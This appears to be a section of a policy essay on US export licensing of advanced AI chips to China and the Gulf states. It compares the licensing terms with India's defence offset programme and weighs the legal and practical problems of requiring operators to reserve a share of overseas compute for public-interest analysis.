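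President Trump announced a bigger deal on December 8. According to a legal note on JD Supra, Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip, for a 25% fee. BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026, but its rule doesn't mention the fee, which the government charges as an import tariff instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the more lenient licence review to chips exported from the United States, and a laboratory there has to test samples of them first. To qualify, Nvidia's H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the United States instead of going straight to China. On entry they incur the 25% tariff that Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes.

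The rule's other conditions depend mostly on what the companies tell BIS:

| Condition | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than the application states | Tests on samples from every shipment | An independent US laboratory |
| China and Macau get at most half as much of the chip's computing power as US customers have received | The exporter's sales figures | BIS |
| No American customer has to wait longer for chips | The exporter's statement and data | BIS |
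| No military user gets access, including over the internet | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of remote users | The exporter, then BIS |

The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. An auditor of compute pledges could work under the same terms. But the laboratory checks only the chip's speed, which is the easiest licence condition to verify because it stays the same whoever uses the chip. For the other conditions, BIS promises to confirm the relevant details routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

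For months there was little to check because so few chips had arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the larger obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China was letting in limited numbers. Each buyer reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

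Sales then rose sharply, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Republic World, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, whereas $2.4 billion would buy 96,000, roughly what ten companies would have received at 10,000 each. Either Nvidia hadn't yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, or the reported figure is too high.

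If all of the $2.4 billion had been H200s taxed at their sale price, the tariff would have raised $600 million. The true figure for that quarter is probably lower. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't say how much of the total came from the H200. Although Washington set the tariff rate, Beijing largely determined the value of the sales it applied to. A licence that reserved 2% of a foreign cluster for public-interest analysis would have the same weakness, because the public would get nothing if the cluster stayed in a warehouse.

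### The Gulf approvals

The American government asked the UAE for investment rather than a share of revenue. In May 2025 the two countries announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. The first licences under the deal reportedly came that October, after the UAE made plans to match the spending dollar for dollar.

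A month later the Commerce Department let G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it didn't spell out. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS would monitor compliance. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential to protect trade secrets, so a ministry owed compute under a licence might never learn how much it was due.

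In July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for much of this trade. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the UAE's government and a list of approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI among the approved companies. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the arrangement left no room for debate within the administration about companies such as G42.

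Any compute condition attached to those companies' future licences would have disappeared with the licences. G42's approval had been in place for less than eight months. Export law exempts BIS from the usual notice and public comment when it makes such changes, so it could add or drop a public-interest condition quickly.

One new condition does apply to G42 and its affiliate Core42, which must become American companies by April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. The rule's preamble and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* give the deadline as April 6, but Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a passage of the rule that gives April 10.

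| Term | What the public knows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching investment in the United States | The promise, but no schedule | The White House announcement named nobody |
| Security and reporting by G42 and Humain | That there are requirements | BIS |
| G42 and Core42 becoming American | The requirement and its deadline | BIS |

Conditions that officials negotiate privately also invite suspicion. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule because the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial. Whether or not the purchase influenced the rule, outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has earned its approval without knowing what it had to do.

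BIS's validated end-user programme for data centres, created in 2024, might have suited a standing duty to provide compute. It offered approved operators continuing access to chips in return for regular reports and on-site reviews. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Sixty years of defence offsets

Countries that buy weapons have long made similar demands of the companies that sell them. In a defence offset, a government buying fighter jets requires the manufacturer to invest locally, buy local parts or share technology. The UAE has its own offset programme, but in the chip deal it was the buyer that had to invest in the seller's country.

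India has required offsets since 2005, usually worth 30% of a large contract. In 2020 its Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government, checked how much foreign suppliers had delivered:

| Offsets in India | Billion rupees | Share of what was due |
|---|---|---|
| Due by December 2018 | 192 | 100% |
| Claimed by suppliers | 114 | 59% |
| Accepted by the defence ministry | 55 | 28% |

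Some of the gap arose because the ministry was still examining claims or had sent them back as incomplete. But the auditors concluded that suppliers had promised offsets to win the main contract and were not earnest about delivering them later. A data-centre operator that has just received its chips would be in much the same position.

India's penalty was 5% a year of the value of whatever a supplier failed to deliver, capped at 20% in total while the main contract ran. Under the same cap, the developer in the opening example would pay at most $40 million for keeping $200 million of pledged compute that is worth $600 million to its own research.

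Offset programmes also use multipliers, which credit a supplier with more than it spends, to encourage work the buyer especially wants. India offered 1.5 rupees of credit for each rupee spent with small firms, and up to three for technology passed to its defence research agency. If a compute licence tripled the credit for hours on the newest model, an operator could meet a 2% pledge by delivering 0.67%. That might be a fair trade for a ministry that needs the newest model, but the published figure should be the hours delivered, before any multiplier.

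A chronic problem with offsets is that companies relabel existing business as new. An aircraft maker that already buys wiring from an Indian supplier, for example, may want to count next year's order towards its obligation. Many programmes accept only new business, but officials rarely know what a company would have bought anyway. The economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne, who collected case studies from many countries in *Arms Trade and Economic Development* (2004), found that offsets created little new or lasting employment and, with few exceptions, brought little significant new technology.

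The UAE's matching investment could have the same defect. In March 2025, two months before the chip agreement, the UAE announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, including in AI infrastructure. The same data centre in Texas might count towards both promises. An offset in chip-hours would be somewhat harder to relabel if an outside recipient used the hours and had received none from the operator before.

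### Can a licence carry a price?

Under the Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court reads this strictly. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, it struck down a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the amount has to match the service, and the value of the cargo was a poor measure of how much a ship used the harbour. A 15% share of Nvidia's revenue would be a far worse measure of the cost of processing a licence.

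A second bar is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

The government's simplest reply is that Nvidia agreed to pay. It could also argue that it was free to refuse the licence altogether, so offering one on terms left Nvidia better off. Both replies are weaker than they sound, because courts sometimes stop the government from making a benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional protection, and a ban on export taxes would mean little if officials could forbid an export and then sell permission. But someone would have to sue, and Nvidia, which would have the clearest right to do so, may be reluctant because it wanted the sales.

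Collecting the 25% as an import tariff is a better answer, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports. An opponent could still argue that the tariff is really an export tax when it falls on chips that enter the country only for testing on their way to China.

A compute condition might fare better than a fee, depending on who gets the compute. If BIS demanded 2% of a cluster for the US government's own use, the condition would look like a tax collected in chip-hours. Reserving 2% for an independent body would raise no revenue and would resemble the limits on use that licences already contain. However, the 2018 Act directs the government to use export controls for national security and foreign policy. Warnings about dangerous AI models fit that purpose reasonably well, and forecasts of a cross-border epidemic might. Most domestic policy analysis probably wouldn't qualify, as under the Defense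 Production Act.

BIS may also lack power over the service itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because nothing was shipped to the user. BIS had also pressed Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. In the November rule, it now claims at least some of that power without such a law. A condition that an operator accepts to get its chips probably has a firmer legal basis than a rule imposed on operators that never applied to BIS for anything.

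### Reserving 2% of an overseas cluster

Suppose BIS lets an operator in Abu Dhabi buy 35,000 chips on condition that it reserves 2% of them for public-interest analysis. That is 700 chips, or 16,800 chip-hours a day. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the reserved compute would be worth about $25 million a year. The cost would fall mainly on the operator, which could rent out only the other 98%. A developer renting space there would lose nothing from its own research unless the reduced supply pushed up its rent.

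An Emirati ministry would be a poor choice of recipient if the operator were G42, because it would be unlikely to complain to Washington about a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. An American agency would be more willing to complain, but choosing one would raise the tax objection again, and other governments might not want the United States running its own work inside their data centres. An independent trustee serving ministries in several countries seems the best choice. It would still need a model, since the operator usually can't lend out a developer's best one. BIS would also have to publish the relevant licence term or give the trustee a copy.

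The trustee could meter the compute it received each month, and the export control officer BIS already has in the UAE could count the chips to confirm the total. The licence would have to name the party that reports the figures. Under the November rule, American companies can receive chips in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries without a licence if reports are filed, but law firms differ on who must file them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report.

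The best penalty would be to delay the next shipment. If the operator wants another 35,000 chips, which would rent for about $3.4 million a day at the same rate, a 90-day delay would cost it about $300 million in revenue. Keeping the trustee's hours for itself for a year would gain the operator $25 million, or about $75 million if the hours were worth three times as much during a race. The delay would deter a breach worth $75 million if the chance of BIS imposing it were better than one in four. But BIS would have nothing left to delay after the last shipment, and the US government may not want to hold up an ally's data centre over missing forecasts.

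The bigger gap is that developers need no export licence for chips they use in the United States. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was there. The large American developers are also the companies most likely to be exempt abroad, as OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are in the UAE. Even without those exemptions, a developer could serve customers from its foreign chips and keep its research on domestic ones, which no licence would cover.

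If a tenth of a developer's compute were abroad and under licence, a condition reserving 2% of the licensed compute would yield 0.2% of the developer's total. Reserving 2% of the total would require a fifth of the overseas chips, which would give the developer a strong reason to build its next data centre in the United States.
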